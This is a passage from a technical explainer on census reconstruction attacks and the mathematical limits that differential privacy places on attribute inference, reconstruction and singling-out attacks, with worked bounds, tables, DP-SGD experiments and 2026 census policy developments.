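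Abowd and colleagues agreed with their critics that some correct guesses aren't leaks. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents are white, so a guess that a resident is white will probably be right even if that resident never answered the census. The ideal baseline would require removing one person's record, repeating the swapping, the tables and the attack, and doing the same for every other person. That would take too much computing, so they used two simple guessers that know the make-up of each block. One names the largest group, as Francis did. The other picks a group at random, with probability proportional to its size.

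The table shows the precision of the attack and of both guessers. "Exposed minority" refers to people whose race or ethnicity differs from that of the largest group on their block, whose block has only one possible reconstruction, and who share their sex and age group with nobody else there.

| Targets | Attacker's other data | Attack | Largest group | Random, in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
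| Everyone | Commercial | 41.2% | 45.9% | 39.9% |
| Everyone | Census quality | 77.9% | 76.6% | 66.3% |
| Exposed minority | Commercial | 95.4% | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| Exposed minority | Census quality | 95.2% | 2.5% | 20.2% |

The top two rows confirm Francis's point. Averaged over everyone, the attack is about as good as always guessing the largest group, and with commercial data it is worse. Precision is low for all methods with commercial data because that data often disagreed with the census about where people lived. For the exposed minority, the attack is right 19 times out of 20, while the better of the two guessers is right about one time in five.

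With commercial data, the exposed minority numbers 908,000 people, or 0.3% of the population. The attack guessed for 587,000 of them and was correct for 560,000. With census-quality data, the group grows to 3.4 million people, and the attack was correct for 2.3 million. Others were also at risk, since among people outside the majority on blocks with fewer than 100 residents, the attack's precision was above 50% and at least 32.6 percentage points higher than proportional random guessing.

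A real attacker couldn't be quite 95% confident. Abowd and colleagues used the true census answers to identify people outside the majority, for whom guessing the largest group is almost always wrong. An attacker would have to rely on the reconstruction instead. Some of the people the reconstruction places outside the majority actually belong to it, because the Bureau swapped their household with another, and the attacker would be wrong about them.

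The baseline also leaves out names, although the attacker has them. Surnames often indicate whether someone is Hispanic or Asian, so Francis and Wagner think the revised figures may still overstate the risk. Abowd and colleagues consider the gap between the attack and the guessers a lower limit on the harm. That is doubtful where names are informative, because using them could raise the baseline well above 21%, while an attack that is already right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 percentage points. Abowd and colleagues expect a wider gap for facts that names don't reveal, such as whether a child is adopted, but they didn't run the attack on such facts.

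Francis and Wagner's measure can show either no loss or a large one for the exposed minority, depending on who counts as a target. If the whole population counts, the attack on this minority has a recall of only 0.2% and scores about 0.65. The majority rule scores 0.99, because 11% of people live on blocks with a single group, so the measure shows no loss. If the evaluator selects the 908,000 people as targets beforehand, which the method allows, the attack scores 0.95 against a baseline of 0.21, and the loss is 0.94. The results differ because the measure compares the best attack score with the best baseline score, even when the two scores come from different people.

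Whether anyone would carry out such an attack is a separate question. Ruggles and Van Riper argue that the census contains little sensitive information and that much of this information is available from sources such as voter registration records. *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census privacy, says there is no documented case of an outsider using decennial census data to reveal an identified person's answers.

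### The choice of protection

Abowd and colleagues also ran the attack on the 2010 data protected in other ways. With the differentially private method that the Bureau adopted for 2020, the attack's precision for the exposed minority fell to about 22%, close to that of proportional random guessing. More swapping worked less well. When they swapped half of all households, precision was still 76% and the statistics were far less accurate than with the 2020 method.

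On 4 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis to stop adding noise to their statistics, as Wang (2026) reported in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*. Cynthia Dwork, a co-inventor of differential privacy, and other researchers objected in an open statement, *An American privacy emergency* (2026). They say the order restricts both agencies to techniques from the early 1970s and will lead to fewer or less useful statistics, weaker privacy protection, or both.

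One older technique is to withhold small counts. Abowd and colleagues found that the rules from the 1980 census would have removed up to 88% of the block-level tables used for drawing voting districts, and would still have provided no provable defence against reconstruction. In August 2026, Census Bureau officials conceded that the ban will prevent the bureau from publishing some data, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families (2026) warns that the losses could include data on race and ethnicity.

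## How differential privacy limits the gain over the baseline

Abowd and colleagues could test household swapping only by attacking it, and a better attack might have revealed more. Differential privacy provides a limit that holds for every attack, including those nobody has invented yet. In its simplest form, which Balle and colleagues proved for reconstruction attacks in general, the limit for a release with ε-differential privacy is

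success ≤ e^ε × baseline.

Suppose an attacker wants to know which of 100 equally likely towns a patient was born in, so the baseline is 1%. If the hospital's release has ε = 1, no attacker can name the right town more than 2.7% of the time.

### Why the bound holds

The proof compares the real release with an imaginary one computed after replacing the target's record with a fixed record. Nobody can learn anything about the target's record from the imaginary release, and differential privacy keeps the real release close to it.

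The attacker here is the informed attacker, who knows every other record and has a prior for the target's record z. Let g(a | z) be the probability that the attack names the value a when the target's record is z. The attack is right if it names t(z), the sensitive attribute in z, so

success = Σ Pr[z] · g(t(z) | z),

where the sum runs over every record the target might have. Now choose any record z₀ as the replacement.

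1. Some releases lead the attacker to name t(z). Replacing z with z₀ changes one person's record, so the real release is at most e^ε times as likely as the imaginary one to be among them: g(t(z) | z) ≤ e^ε · g(t(z) | z₀).
2. This holds for every z, so it also holds on average: success ≤ e^ε · Σ Pr[z] · g(t(z) | z₀).
3. The remaining sum is the attack's success on the imaginary release. How often the attack names each value no longer depends on z, so records with the same value can be grouped together: Σ Pr[z] · g(t(z) | z₀) = Σₐ Pr[t = a] · g(a | z₀).
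4. The attack names only one value, so the probabilities g(a | z₀) add up to at most 1. The sum in step 3 is therefore at most the largest prior probability, which is the baseline.

In the example of the 100 towns, an attack on the imaginary release is right at most 1% of the time. Putting the real record back multiplies this success rate by at most e.

### Where the bound is useless

At ε = 1 and a baseline of 50%, the bound is 136%, which rules out nothing. The bound exceeds 100% whenever the baseline is above e^−ε, which is 37% at ε = 1. A yes-or-no attribute has a baseline of at least 50%, so for such attributes the bound can be useful only if ε is below ln 2, about 0.69.

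The proof limits only how much more often the attack is right. Differential privacy also limits how much less often it is wrong. With a baseline of 50%, an attack on the imaginary release is wrong at least half the time. Putting the real record back can divide that probability by at most e, so the attack is still wrong at least 0.5 / e = 18.4% of the time and right at most 81.6%. In general,

success ≤ 1 − e^−ε · (1 − baseline).

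This limit is below 100% for every baseline below 100%. At a baseline of 1%, however, it is 63.6%, which is much looser than the original bound of 2.7%.

### The trade-off function

Kulynych and colleagues combine the two limits using the trade-off function, on which Jinshuo Dong, Aaron Roth and Weijie Su based a more general form of differential privacy.

Imagine a tester who sees a release and must decide whether the data holder computed it from dataset S or from S′, which differs in one record. Deciding on S when the data was S′ is a false alarm, and deciding on S′ when the data was S is a miss. A release algorithm has the trade-off function f if no tester with a false-alarm rate of α can have a miss rate below f(α), whichever two datasets the tester is comparing. If f(α) = 1 − α, the release is no help, because a tester who ignores it and raises the alarm at random does just as well.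 For ε-differential privacy,

f(α) = max{1 − e^ε · α, e^−ε · (1 − α)}.

At ε = 1, a tester who accepts a 1% false alarm rate misses at least 97.3% of the real cases, and one who accepts a 50% rate still misses at least 18.4%.

Any set E of releases defines a test, in which the tester decides on S if the release is in E. The false-alarm rate is Pr[M(S′) ∈ E], and the miss rate is 1 − Pr[M(S) ∈ E]. Therefore

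Pr[M(S) ∈ E] ≤ 1 − f(Pr[M(S′) ∈ E]).

Kulynych and colleagues use this inequality in place of the factor e^ε. Their proof otherwise resembles the one above.

1. For each possible record z, the attack's success on the real release satisfies g(t(z) | z) ≤ 1 − f(g(t(z) | z₀)).
2. Averaging over z gives a limit on the success, but this limit is the average of many values of 1 − f.
3. The curve 1 − f is concave, meaning that it never bends upwards. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a concave function is at most the function of the average. The average can therefore move inside f.
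4. The average inside f is again the attack's success on the imaginary release, which is at most the baseline. Since 1 − f never falls as its input rises, success ≤ 1 − f(baseline).

As an example of the third step, suppose the attribute is equally likely to be yes or no, ε = 1, and the attack on the imaginary release guesses yes 10% of the time and no 90%. On the real release, it guesses correctly for at most 27.2% of people with yes and 96.3% of people with no, which averages 61.8%. Applying 1 − f to the average of 10% and 90%, which is 50%, gives 81.6%. Using Jensen's inequality makes the limit looser here, but the looser limit depends only on the baseline, not on how the attack works.

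For ε-differential privacy, the trade-off bound is the lower of the two limits derived earlier. It is more useful for noise that a single ε describes badly, such as Gaussian noise.

The formula predates the 2025 paper. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, bounded reconstruction with a "blow-up function", which is 1 minus the trade-off function. Kaissis, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding data reconstruction attacks with the hypothesis testing interpretation of differential privacy*, wrote the bound as 1 − f(κ), where f is the trade-off function and κ is the baseline.

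### Attributes with two possible values

An informed attacker who also knows everything about the target except a yes-or-no attribute has only two candidate records to choose between. The trade-off bound overstates how much this attacker can gain. If z₀ is one of the two candidates, replacing that candidate with z₀ changes nothing, but the bound allows for a gain from the replacement for both.

Kulynych and colleagues therefore compare the two candidates directly. Let π be the prior probability of yes, and let α be the probability that the attack names yes when the truth is no. The attack is then a test with false-alarm rate α, so it correctly names yes at most 1 − f(α) of the time. Its total success is at most

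(1 − π)(1 − α) + π(1 − f(α)),

and the limit is the highest value this can take for any α. With ε-differential privacy, f consists of two straight lines that meet where α = 1/(1 + e^ε), so the highest value lies at that corner or at one of the ends. At the ends the attacker always guesses no or always guesses yes. Hence

success ≤ max{baseline, e^ε / (1 + e^ε)}.

At ε = 1 and a baseline of 50%, differential privacy limits the attacker's accuracy to 73.1%. A yes-or-no survey answer randomised with ε = 1 is true with the same probability, so an attacker who believes the answer reaches the limit.

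At ε = 1, the attacker gains nothing if the baseline is above 73.1%. The drunk-driving survey has ε = ln 3, so e^ε / (1 + e^ε) is 75%, which is why its answers didn't help the attacker when the baseline was 80%. When the baseline was 50%, they raised the attacker's success to 75%, the most any release with this ε allows.

### Limiting the odds

*A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues, 2025) improves on the trade-off bound for attributes with any number of values. The proof uses odds, the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong.

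Suppose the attacker has seen a release o and decided on a guess that had prior probability b, so the prior odds were b / (1 − b). By Bayes' theorem, the odds after seeing o are the prior odds multiplied by

Pr[o | the guess is right] / Pr[o | the guess is wrong].

Each of these probabilities is an average over possible records for the target. Changing one record for another changes the probability of o by a factor of at most e^ε, so the ratio is at most e^ε too. The release therefore multiplies the odds by at most e^ε. Converting the odds back to a probability gives

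success ≤ e^ε · b / (1 − b + e^ε · b).

The limit rises with b, and b is never more than the baseline, so the limit still holds if the baseline replaces b. The next table compares the four limits at ε = 1. The last column has no entry for low baselines because an attribute with two values can't have a baseline below 50%.

| Baseline | e^ε × baseline | Trade-off bound | Odds bound | Two-value bound |
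|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.7% | – |
| 10% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 23.2% | – |
| 50% | 136% | 81.6% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| 80% | 217% | 92.6% | 91.6% | 80% |

For a rare value, the choice of formula hardly matters. At higher baselines it can decide whether a release looks safe.

The odds bound is looser than the two-value bound at 80% because it applies to every individual release, including the most revealing one. In the drunk-driving survey with a baseline of 80%, a recorded "no" made the attacker's guess 92% likely to be right, which is exactly the odds bound for ε = ln 3. Averaged over both recorded answers, the attacker's accuracy was still 80%.

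Swanberg and colleagues proved that their limit is exact for coin-flip surveys if no value is more than e^ε times as common as another. Their method also covers attacks on many people at once. If the targets' records are independent, the chance of making at least a given number of correct guesses is no greater than the chance of getting at least that many heads from biased coins, one per target, each landing heads with the probability given by the odds bound. For 1,000 people with a baseline of 50% and ε = 1, an attacker can expect at most 731 correct guesses, and the chance of more than 780 is below 0.1%.

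### Reconstruction and singling out

The trade-off proof also applies to attacks that don't guess an attribute. Kulynych and colleagues replace "the guess is right" with a score q(z; output) between 0 and 1, which measures how well the attacker's output works against a target with record z. The baseline is the highest average score that any single output can reach when z is drawn from the prior. Three choices of q cover three kinds of attack.

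| Attack | What the attacker outputs | When the score is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute inference | A value of the attribute | The value is the target's |
| Reconstruction | A complete record ẑ | ℓ(z, ẑ) ≤ γ |
| Singling out | A description | The description fits the target and none of the other records |

A description singles out a person if it fits their record in a dataset and no others. Kulynych and colleagues give the example of a vegan concert pianist who speaks Dutch and was born on 15 March. Singling out is a step towards re-identification. Aloni Cohen and Kobbi Nissim defined it mathematically in 2020 to interpret a term in European data protection law.

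The attacker could trivially succeed with a description that fits every record the target might have but no one else's. The definition therefore allows only descriptions whose prior probability of fitting the target is at most a small number w, so the baseline is also at most w. With w = 1/5,000 and ε = 1, an attacker singles out the target with probability at most e^ε × w = e / 5,000, or about 0.05%.

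In each case the proof replaces the target's record with z₀, which makes the output independent of the target, and then applies f to the baseline. A data holder can therefore calculate the curve 1 − f once and use it to find the limits for all three attacks. Attacks with different baselines still have different limits. A full record is usually much harder to guess than one attribute, so the same ε may prevent reconstruction while allowing an attacker to infer a yes-or-no fact accurately.

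*Integral Probability Boundaries* (2026), which shares authors with the 2025 paper, derives the same limits from a more general theory and calls them the tightest known in many settings. But when Swanberg and colleagues compared methods for an attack on a single record protected by Gaussian noise, their own method gave substantially lower limits.

### A limit for every baseline

Data holders may not know what attackers already know, or may have a reason to choose a flatteringly low baseline. They can avoid choosing one by calculating the largest gain at any baseline. The trade-off bound gives

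gain ≤ 1 − f(baseline) − baseline ≤ η, where η = max over α of [1 − f(α) − α].

If a test for one person's record has false-alarm rate α, its highest possible rate of correct alarms is 1 − f(α). So η is the largest possible difference between the two rates. No attack on an attribute can gain more than η over its baseline.

Mathematicians call the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event their total variation distance, and η limits this distance for any two datasets that differ in one record. It corresponds to (ε, δ)-differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = η. With ε-differential privacy, the maximum occurs at the corner of f, where α = 1/(1 + e^ε), and

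η = (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1).

Under the odds bound, the largest possible gain over the baseline is (e^(ε/2) − 1)/(e^(ε/2) + 1). This maximum occurs when the baseline is 1/(1 + e^(ε/2)).

| ε | Largest gain, trade-off bound (points) | Largest gain, odds bound (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 46.2 | 24.5 |
| 5 | 98.7 | 84.8 |
| 10 | 99.99 | 98.7 |

For high-risk cases, such as the public release of a model, Kulynych and colleagues recommend a limit on the gain that holds for every baseline. This limit can be very pessimistic for any particular attack. At ε = 5, the trade-off bound allows a gain of 98.7 percentage points only if the baseline is about 0.7%. If the baseline is one in a million, the bound allows a success rate of at most 0.015%.

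### Gaussian noise

Many data holders add Gaussian noise, which is drawn from a bell curve. Suppose the noise has standard deviation 1 and replacing one record changes a statistic by at most 1. An attacker choosing between two candidate records may then be comparing bell curves centred on 0 and 1. At a published value of 3, the second curve is about 12 times as high as the first, and at 5 it is about 90 times as high. The ratio grows without limit as the published value increases, so Gaussian noise doesn't satisfy ε-differential privacy for any ε.

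The looser (ε, δ) version allows for such rare, revealing values. Kaissis and colleagues give its limit as e^ε × baseline + δ. With Δ = σ and the common choice δ = 0.00001, ε is about 4.4, so a baseline of 1% gives a limit of about 80%, although values that favour one candidate so strongly are extremely unlikely.

Balle and colleagues get a much lower limit by averaging powers of the ratio instead of using its largest value. For two datasets that differ in one record, let L be the ratio of the probabilities they give to a release. Rényi differential privacy of order r limits the average of Lʳ, taken over releases from the dataset in the denominator, to e^((r − 1)ε). Balle and colleagues again replace the target's record with a fixed one, then use Hölder's inequality to separate the effect of the prior from the effect of the ratio. The result is

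success ≤ (κ · e^ε)^((r − 1)/r),

where κ is the baseline. As r grows without limit, this becomes e^ε × κ.

For Gaussian noise, the guarantee at order r has ε = rρ, where ρ = Δ² / (2σ²). The number ρ is the parameter of "zero-concentrated" differential privacy, which makes this promise for every r above 1, so an analyst can pick the order that gives the lowest limit. Taking logarithms,

log(limit) = −log(1/κ) − ρ + log(1/κ)/r + rρ.

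The last two terms have the smallest sum when r = √(log(1/κ)/ρ), and the limit becomes

success ≤ exp(−(√log(1/κ) − √ρ)²).

This requires ρ < log(1/κ). With κ = 1% and ρ = 0.5, the best order is about 3, and the limit is 12.6%.

The trade-off function gives a lower limit still, because it uses the two bell curves themselves instead of averages that only partly describe them. To get the most correct alarms for a given false-alarm rate, a tester raises the alarm whenever the published value is above a threshold. If the threshold cuts off the top 1% of the lower curve, it lies 2.33 standard deviations above that curve's centre. The other curve's centre is Δ/σ standard deviations higher, so more of that curve lies above the threshold. In general,

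success ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + Δ/σ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Since ρ = 0.5 means Δ = σ, the limit at κ = 1% is Φ(−2.33 + 1), or 9.2%.

| Method, with Δ = σ | Limit at a baseline of 1% | Limit at a baseline of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| e^ε × baseline + δ, with δ = 0.00001 | 80% | none |
| Balle and colleagues | 12.6% | 98.4% |
| Trade-off curve | 9.2% | 84.1% |
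| Swanberg and colleagues | 8.7% | 69.1% |

The last row uses an extended odds bound, which adds a correction for δ and takes the pair (ε, δ) that gives the lowest limit. At a baseline of 50%, this limit is exact for two candidates whose bell curves are Δ apart.

All these limits depend on the ratio Δ/σ, so if data holders can justify a smaller Δ, they need less noise to get the same limit for the same baseline. *Ball Differential Privacy* (2026) justifies a smaller Δ for attackers who already know that the target's record lies within a certain distance of a known one, because swapping one such record for another changes the statistic less. However, an attacker who has narrowed down the candidates this far may have a higher baseline.

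Hayes and colleagues tested how close real attacks can come to the limit when a model is trained with DP-SGD, the standard method of training neural networks with differential privacy. DP-SGD caps each record's influence on every training step and adds Gaussian noise. The attacker saw every step and had to decide which of ten equally likely images was in the training data. The attack's success rate came close to the limit from the blow-up function. At ε = 10, that limit is about 76%, while the limit from Balle and colleagues' method rules out almost nothing. At ε = 100, neither limit is useful.

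They also found that models with the same (ε, δ) can differ in risk. They trained models for 100 steps, varying the share of the records used in each step and adjusting the noise so that every model had ε = 4 and δ = 0.00001.

| Share of records used per step | Limit | Attack's success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 20% | About 15% |
| 99% | About 35% | About 32% |

The trade-off bound computed from ε and δ alone is 98% for both models. Data holders who publish only those two numbers, and not the full trade-off curve, therefore leave out a great deal of information.

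### From resistance to attacks back to differential privacy

Balle and colleagues also proved a converse. If an algorithm resists exact reconstruction for a sufficiently wide range of priors, it must be differentially private.

Take any two different records z and z′, and suppose the attacker knows that the target's record is one of them. Give z the prior probability 1/(e^ε + 1) and z′ the rest. If, for every such pair and every choice of the other records, no attack names the right candidate with probability above γ, the algorithm satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy with

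δ = max{0, (e^ε + 1)γ − e^ε}.

For the proof, choose any set E of releases and consider an attacker who names z when the release is in E and z′ when it isn't. Write P for the probability that the release is in E if the record is z, and P′ for the same probability if it is z′. The attacker's success is

[P + e^ε · (1 − P′)] / (e^ε + 1) ≤ γ.

Rearranging gives P − e^ε · P′ ≤ (e^ε + 1)γ − e^ε, which is the condition for (ε, δ)-differential privacy with the right-hand side as δ. The guarantee holds for every set E and every pair of records, because the argument assumed nothing specific about either.

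The baseline for these priors is e^ε / (e^ε + 1), or 73.1% at ε = 1. If no attack beats it, then γ equals the baseline and δ is zero. Conversely, the two-value bound shows that no attack can beat this baseline under ε-differential privacy. An algorithm therefore satisfies ε-differential privacy exactly when no attack can beat the baseline for these priors. If the best attack reaches just 74% at ε = 1, the theorem guarantees only δ = 0.033, thousands of times the usual 0.00001.

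The theorem requires protection for every pair of records, including pairs that differ in all their attributes. A hospital could prevent anyone from inferring who has diabetes and still publish every patient's exact age. This would protect pairs that differ only in diabetes, but the release wouldn't be differentially private because it would distinguish records that differ in age.

### What the proofs assume

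Except for the result for many targets, these proofs assume an informed attacker. Attackers who know less can't succeed more often, but the formulas must use the informed attacker's baseline, which may be higher than an outsider's.

Suppose a dataset contains identical twins and an outsider wants to know whether one of them has a genetic marker. The outsider's baseline is 50%. The informed attacker has the other twin's record, so their baseline is close to 100% and the limit is correct but uninformative. For the outsider, changing the marker would mean changing both twins' records, so the release can multiply the outsider's odds by up to e^(2ε) instead of e^ε. At ε = 1, this raises the outsider's limit to 88.1% rather than 73.1%. For this reason, Swanberg and colleagues require the unknown records to be independent.

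An outsider who learns a population pattern from the release may also gain more over their own baseline than the formulas allow. The informed attacker's baseline already includes this pattern, because that attacker could have found it in the other records.

The proofs also assume that each person has one record, or that the guarantee covers all of a person's records together. If a hospital protects each stay separately at ε = 1, the factor for a patient with three stays is e³, or about 20. For a yes-or-no fact that appears in all three records, the limit at a baseline of 50% rises from 73.1% to 95.3%. Kulynych and colleagues raise the same problem for internet text, where facts about one person may appear in many documents.

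Some definitions of differential privacy are based on adding or removing one person's record instead of replacing it. The trade-off bound holds under both kinds of definition, because the imaginary release can leave the target out. The odds and two-value bounds, however, compare different possible records for the target. When the definition is based on adding or removing records, going from one possible record to another takes a removal and an addition, so a data holder would have to use 2ε instead of ε in those formulas.

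## What the limits say about real releases and weaker attackers

The US Census Bureau published the state-level tables of the 2020 census with ε = 10.6 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Kulynych and colleagues calculated how much an informed attacker could gain from these tables, and the result depends heavily on the method.

| What the calculation uses | Largest gain at any baseline (points) |
|---|---|
| Only ε and δ | over 99 |
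| Rényi averages, as in Balle and colleagues' bound | 73 |
| The trade-off curve | 52 |

The noise is the same in all three rows, but the lower rows describe it more fully. A bell curve with Δ/σ = 1.41, or ρ = 1, roughly reproduces the figures. At a baseline of 20%, the formula based on averages gives a limit of 93%, a gain of 73 points. The trade-off curve allows the largest gain at a baseline of 24%, where the limit is 76%. At other baselines, the same approximate curve gives:

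| Baseline | Limit on success | Limit on gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.06% | 1.05 |
| 1% | 18.1% | 17.1 |
| 10% | 55.3% | 45.3 |
| 24% | 76.0% | 52.0 |
| 50% | 92.1% | 42.1 |
| 90% | 99.6% | 9.6 |
| 99.99% | 99.99999% | 0.01 |

For a fact with two equally likely values, the two-value bound lowers the limit from 92.1% to 76%.

Kulynych and colleagues also consider an attacker trying to infer whether someone has a disease that affects one person in 10,000. They say the attacker can gain less than 0.001 points, but their general formula doesn't give that figure. Guessing "no" is right 99.99% of the time, so the most anyone could gain is 0.01 points, and the formula allows nearly that much. The two-value bound does support their figure, because it limits the gain to less than a billionth of a point. If the baseline were 0.01%, as for a secret with 10,000 equally likely values, the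 general formula would allow a gain of about 1 point.

The tables can reveal something about who has the disease even when the gain in accuracy is negligible. On the same curve, an attacker who wrongly names one in 10,000 healthy people could find up to 1% of the patients. At that limit, about 1% of the people named would have the disease, compared with 0.01% of the population.

The state tables are also only one of eight levels, which run from the whole country down to single blocks. Each person counts at every level, and the values of ρ add up. If a second level had as much noise as the state tables, their combined ρ would be 2, and the largest gain would rise from 52 to 68 points.

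### Less noise for the same limit

A lower estimate of the risk lets a data holder add less noise. Kulynych and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a small language model OpenAI released in 2019. They trained it with DP-SGD to classify sentences as positive or negative, using five noise levels with ε between 1.45 and 3.95. They required that no reconstruction attack gain more than 15 points at any baseline.

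Meeting this requirement took so much noise under the older method that the model classified only 52% of sentences correctly, hardly better than a coin toss. About 20% less noise was enough according to the trade-off curve, and accuracy rose to 70%. The model with less noise leaks more, but both models meet the requirement because the older method had overestimated the leak.

The improvement was smaller for a classifier of small colour photographs, whose accuracy rose from 65% to 68% with a permitted gain of 25 points. In a third test, a data holder answered statistical queries with ε = 0.2 each and wanted to keep the gain below 20 points at a baseline of 10%. The data holder could answer 5 queries using the standard software and 15 using the trade-off curve.

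### Whole images and single facts

Experiments on images suggest that much larger values of ε can still prevent reconstruction. Balle and colleagues' attacker has every training picture except one and tries to reconstruct it. The attacker trains many copies of the classifier, each with a different substitute for the missing picture, and then trains a second neural network to reconstruct the substitute from each copy's weights. Finally, the attacker applies this network to the released model's weights to try to reconstruct the missing picture.

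This worked on ordinary classifiers of handwritten digits and small colour photographs, especially when the attacker knew the random weights that training started from. It failed when Balle and colleagues trained the classifiers with DP-SGD, even at values of ε far too large to stop an informed attacker from inferring membership.

A better attack might have succeeded, so Hayes and colleagues built one that uses the noisy updates from every training step. It began to work at an ε between 100 and 1,000 for the digits and between 1,000 and 10,000 for the photographs.

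In their attack with a list of ten pictures, which came close to the theoretical limit in the previous section, the attacker calculates how each picture would have changed the model at each step and chooses the one that best matches the noisy updates. The photograph classifier was 89.1% accurate at ε = 10, compared with 61.9% at ε = 1 and 93.9% for the best model without noise.

An attacker with a list of ten has a baseline of 10%, while one who must produce the picture from nothing has a baseline close to zero. The next table shows the effect for Gaussian noise with ε = 10 and δ = 0.00001, where Δ/σ is about 2. The first row uses the two-value bound, and the other rows use the trade-off bound.

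| Secret | Equally likely values | Limit on success |
|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no fact | 2 | 84% |
| One picture from a list | 10 | 76% |
| Four digits of a licence plate | 10,000 | 4.3% |
| A nine-digit identity number | 1 billion | 0.003% |

Hayes and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants only the licence plate in a photograph. If the attacker already knows three of the four digits, only ten possibilities are left, so the limit rises from 4.3% to 76%.

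### How the limit depends on dimension

An approximate copy of a picture can be as harmful as an exact one, so the baseline has to count close guesses as successes. Suppose a record consists of d numbers and is equally likely to lie anywhere in a d-dimensional ball of radius 1. A fixed guess has at most a 2⁻ᵈ chance of being within 1/2 of the record. Under ε-differential privacy, an attacker's chance of getting that close is at most e^ε · 2⁻ᵈ, which is tiny unless ε is near or above 0.69d. For the digit images, which have 784 pixels, 0.69d is about 543. Balle and colleagues proved more generally that, under mild conditions on the attacker's prior knowledge, an ε that grows more slowly than d is enough to prevent reconstruction.

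Whether an attack could succeed above that level remained open until Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli (2026), in *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy*, answered the question for linear regression. They measure privacy by ρ, and their lower limit on the attacker's error holds for any algorithm and any attack. If the target's d numbers are independent draws from a standard bell curve, it becomes

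average squared error / error of the best guess without the release ≥ e^(−2ρ/d).

| ρ/d | Smallest possible share of the error |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 82% |
| 1 | 14% |
| 3 | 0.2% |

To show that reconstruction is possible when ρ is much larger than d, they attacked a linear regression with noise added to its fitted weights. The attacker knows every record except the target. In a fitted regression, each record pulls the weights towards values that would predict it better, and a penalty pulls them towards zero. At the exact solution, these pulls cancel out.

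1. The attacker calculates the pull of every known record and of the penalty at the released weights, and adds them up.
2. At the exact solution, this sum would be equal and opposite to the target's pull. At the released weights, the noise makes the match approximate.
3. A record pulls along the direction of its own values, so the sum is a blurred and rescaled copy of the target's record.
4. The attacker rescales it to the typical size of a record. The result may be a negative of the picture, which leaves two versions to choose from.

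When the regression uses suitable settings and has at least as many records as dimensions, the attack's relative squared error is at most a constant times d/ρ. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues confirmed the pattern on photographs of elephants and pandas at several resolutions, where the error depended on ρ/d and reconstruction began to work when ρ was roughly equal to d.

Hayes and colleagues' results for neural networks are broadly consistent with this. At δ = 0.00001, a ρ equal to the number of pixel values in an image corresponds to an ε of about 970 for the digits and 3,400 for the colour photographs. Both fall within the ranges where their attack began to work.

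However, the number of pixel values can overstate the protection, because neighbouring pixels resemble each other. If all records lie in a subspace of s dimensions that the attacker knows, the threshold falls from about d to about s. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues tested this on photographs of frogs and trucks with 3,072 values each. The attacker used the other photographs to find the directions in which pictures vary most, and searched for the target only along those directions. With a suitable number of directions, the attack needed a smaller ρ. With only ten, some error remained however large ρ was, because ten directions can't represent a whole photograph.

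For a yes-or-no fact, the relevant dimension is roughly one. At ρ = 100, the formula for bell-curve data implies that an attacker estimating a record of 12,288 numbers still has at least 98% of the original squared error. But at the same ρ, an attacker choosing between two equally likely records could be right almost every time.

### Measuring error in features

Pixel error can miss what a reconstruction reveals, so *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (Bourne and Allison, 2026) lets the data holder choose which features of a record to measure. It then derives a lower limit on an attacker's average error in those features.

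A data holder can calculate the limit before training because it combines two quantities available by then. The first is the most information, in bits, that training can reveal about a record, which depends only on the noise and on the share of records used in each step. The second is how unpredictable the chosen features are across the population, which is estimated from a sample.

The lower limit on an attack's error is given as a share of the error made by the best guess without the model. For photographs of celebrities at ε = 16, any attack makes at least 51.3% of that error when error is measured in pixels. The figure is 58.8% when error is measured in neural network features chosen to match human judgements of similarity. The classifier trained at this ε was 96.1% accurate, one percentage point below the version trained without noise. At ε = 8, the pixel figure was between 68% and 75%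 on all four datasets tested.

The true minimum may be higher than Bourne and Allison's result. To handle large images, they divide each one into small blocks and assume that all the leaked information could be about every block. They found that this assumption alone lowers the result by 10 to 33 percentage points.

But the guarantee is an average over the population, so an attacker may reconstruct some people's pictures much more accurately. A data holder could also choose a single attribute as the feature. A yes-or-no attribute contains at most one bit, so this kind of limit does not rule out any attack once training may leak a full bit.

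### Noise for nearby records

*Ball Differential Privacy* applies to models trained on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a text or image. It reduces the noise by hiding only the replacement of a record with another within a chosen radius r, and it adds noise in proportion to r.

The paper tests this on seven datasets, with r set to the median distance between records with the same label. At ε = 2, accuracy in its results table is 0.57 to 36.47 percentage points higher than with ordinary differential privacy. The largest gain, from 27.1% to 63.6%, was for sorting bank customers' questions into 77 types. Another passage in the paper gives a range of 0.03 to 14 points, which doesn't match the table.

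Less noise also made some attacks more successful. For photographs at ε = 8, an attacker with ten candidates identified the right one 37.3% of the time, compared with 27.8% under ordinary differential privacy. This test used a larger r, set at the 80th percentile of the distances. The theoretical limit was 59.9% in both cases.

Protection weakens for records further apart than the radius r. At the paper's settings for ε = 2, an attacker choosing between two equally likely records can be right at most 59% of the time if the records are r apart. The limit rises to 75% at a distance of 3r and 99% at 10r. When r is the median distance between records with the same label, half of those pairs are further apart than r.

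The guarantee doesn't cover changes to labels. If a hospital trains a model to predict diagnoses, the diagnosis is the label, so the guarantee doesn't protect the attribute that patients may most want to hide.

### Attackers who know less

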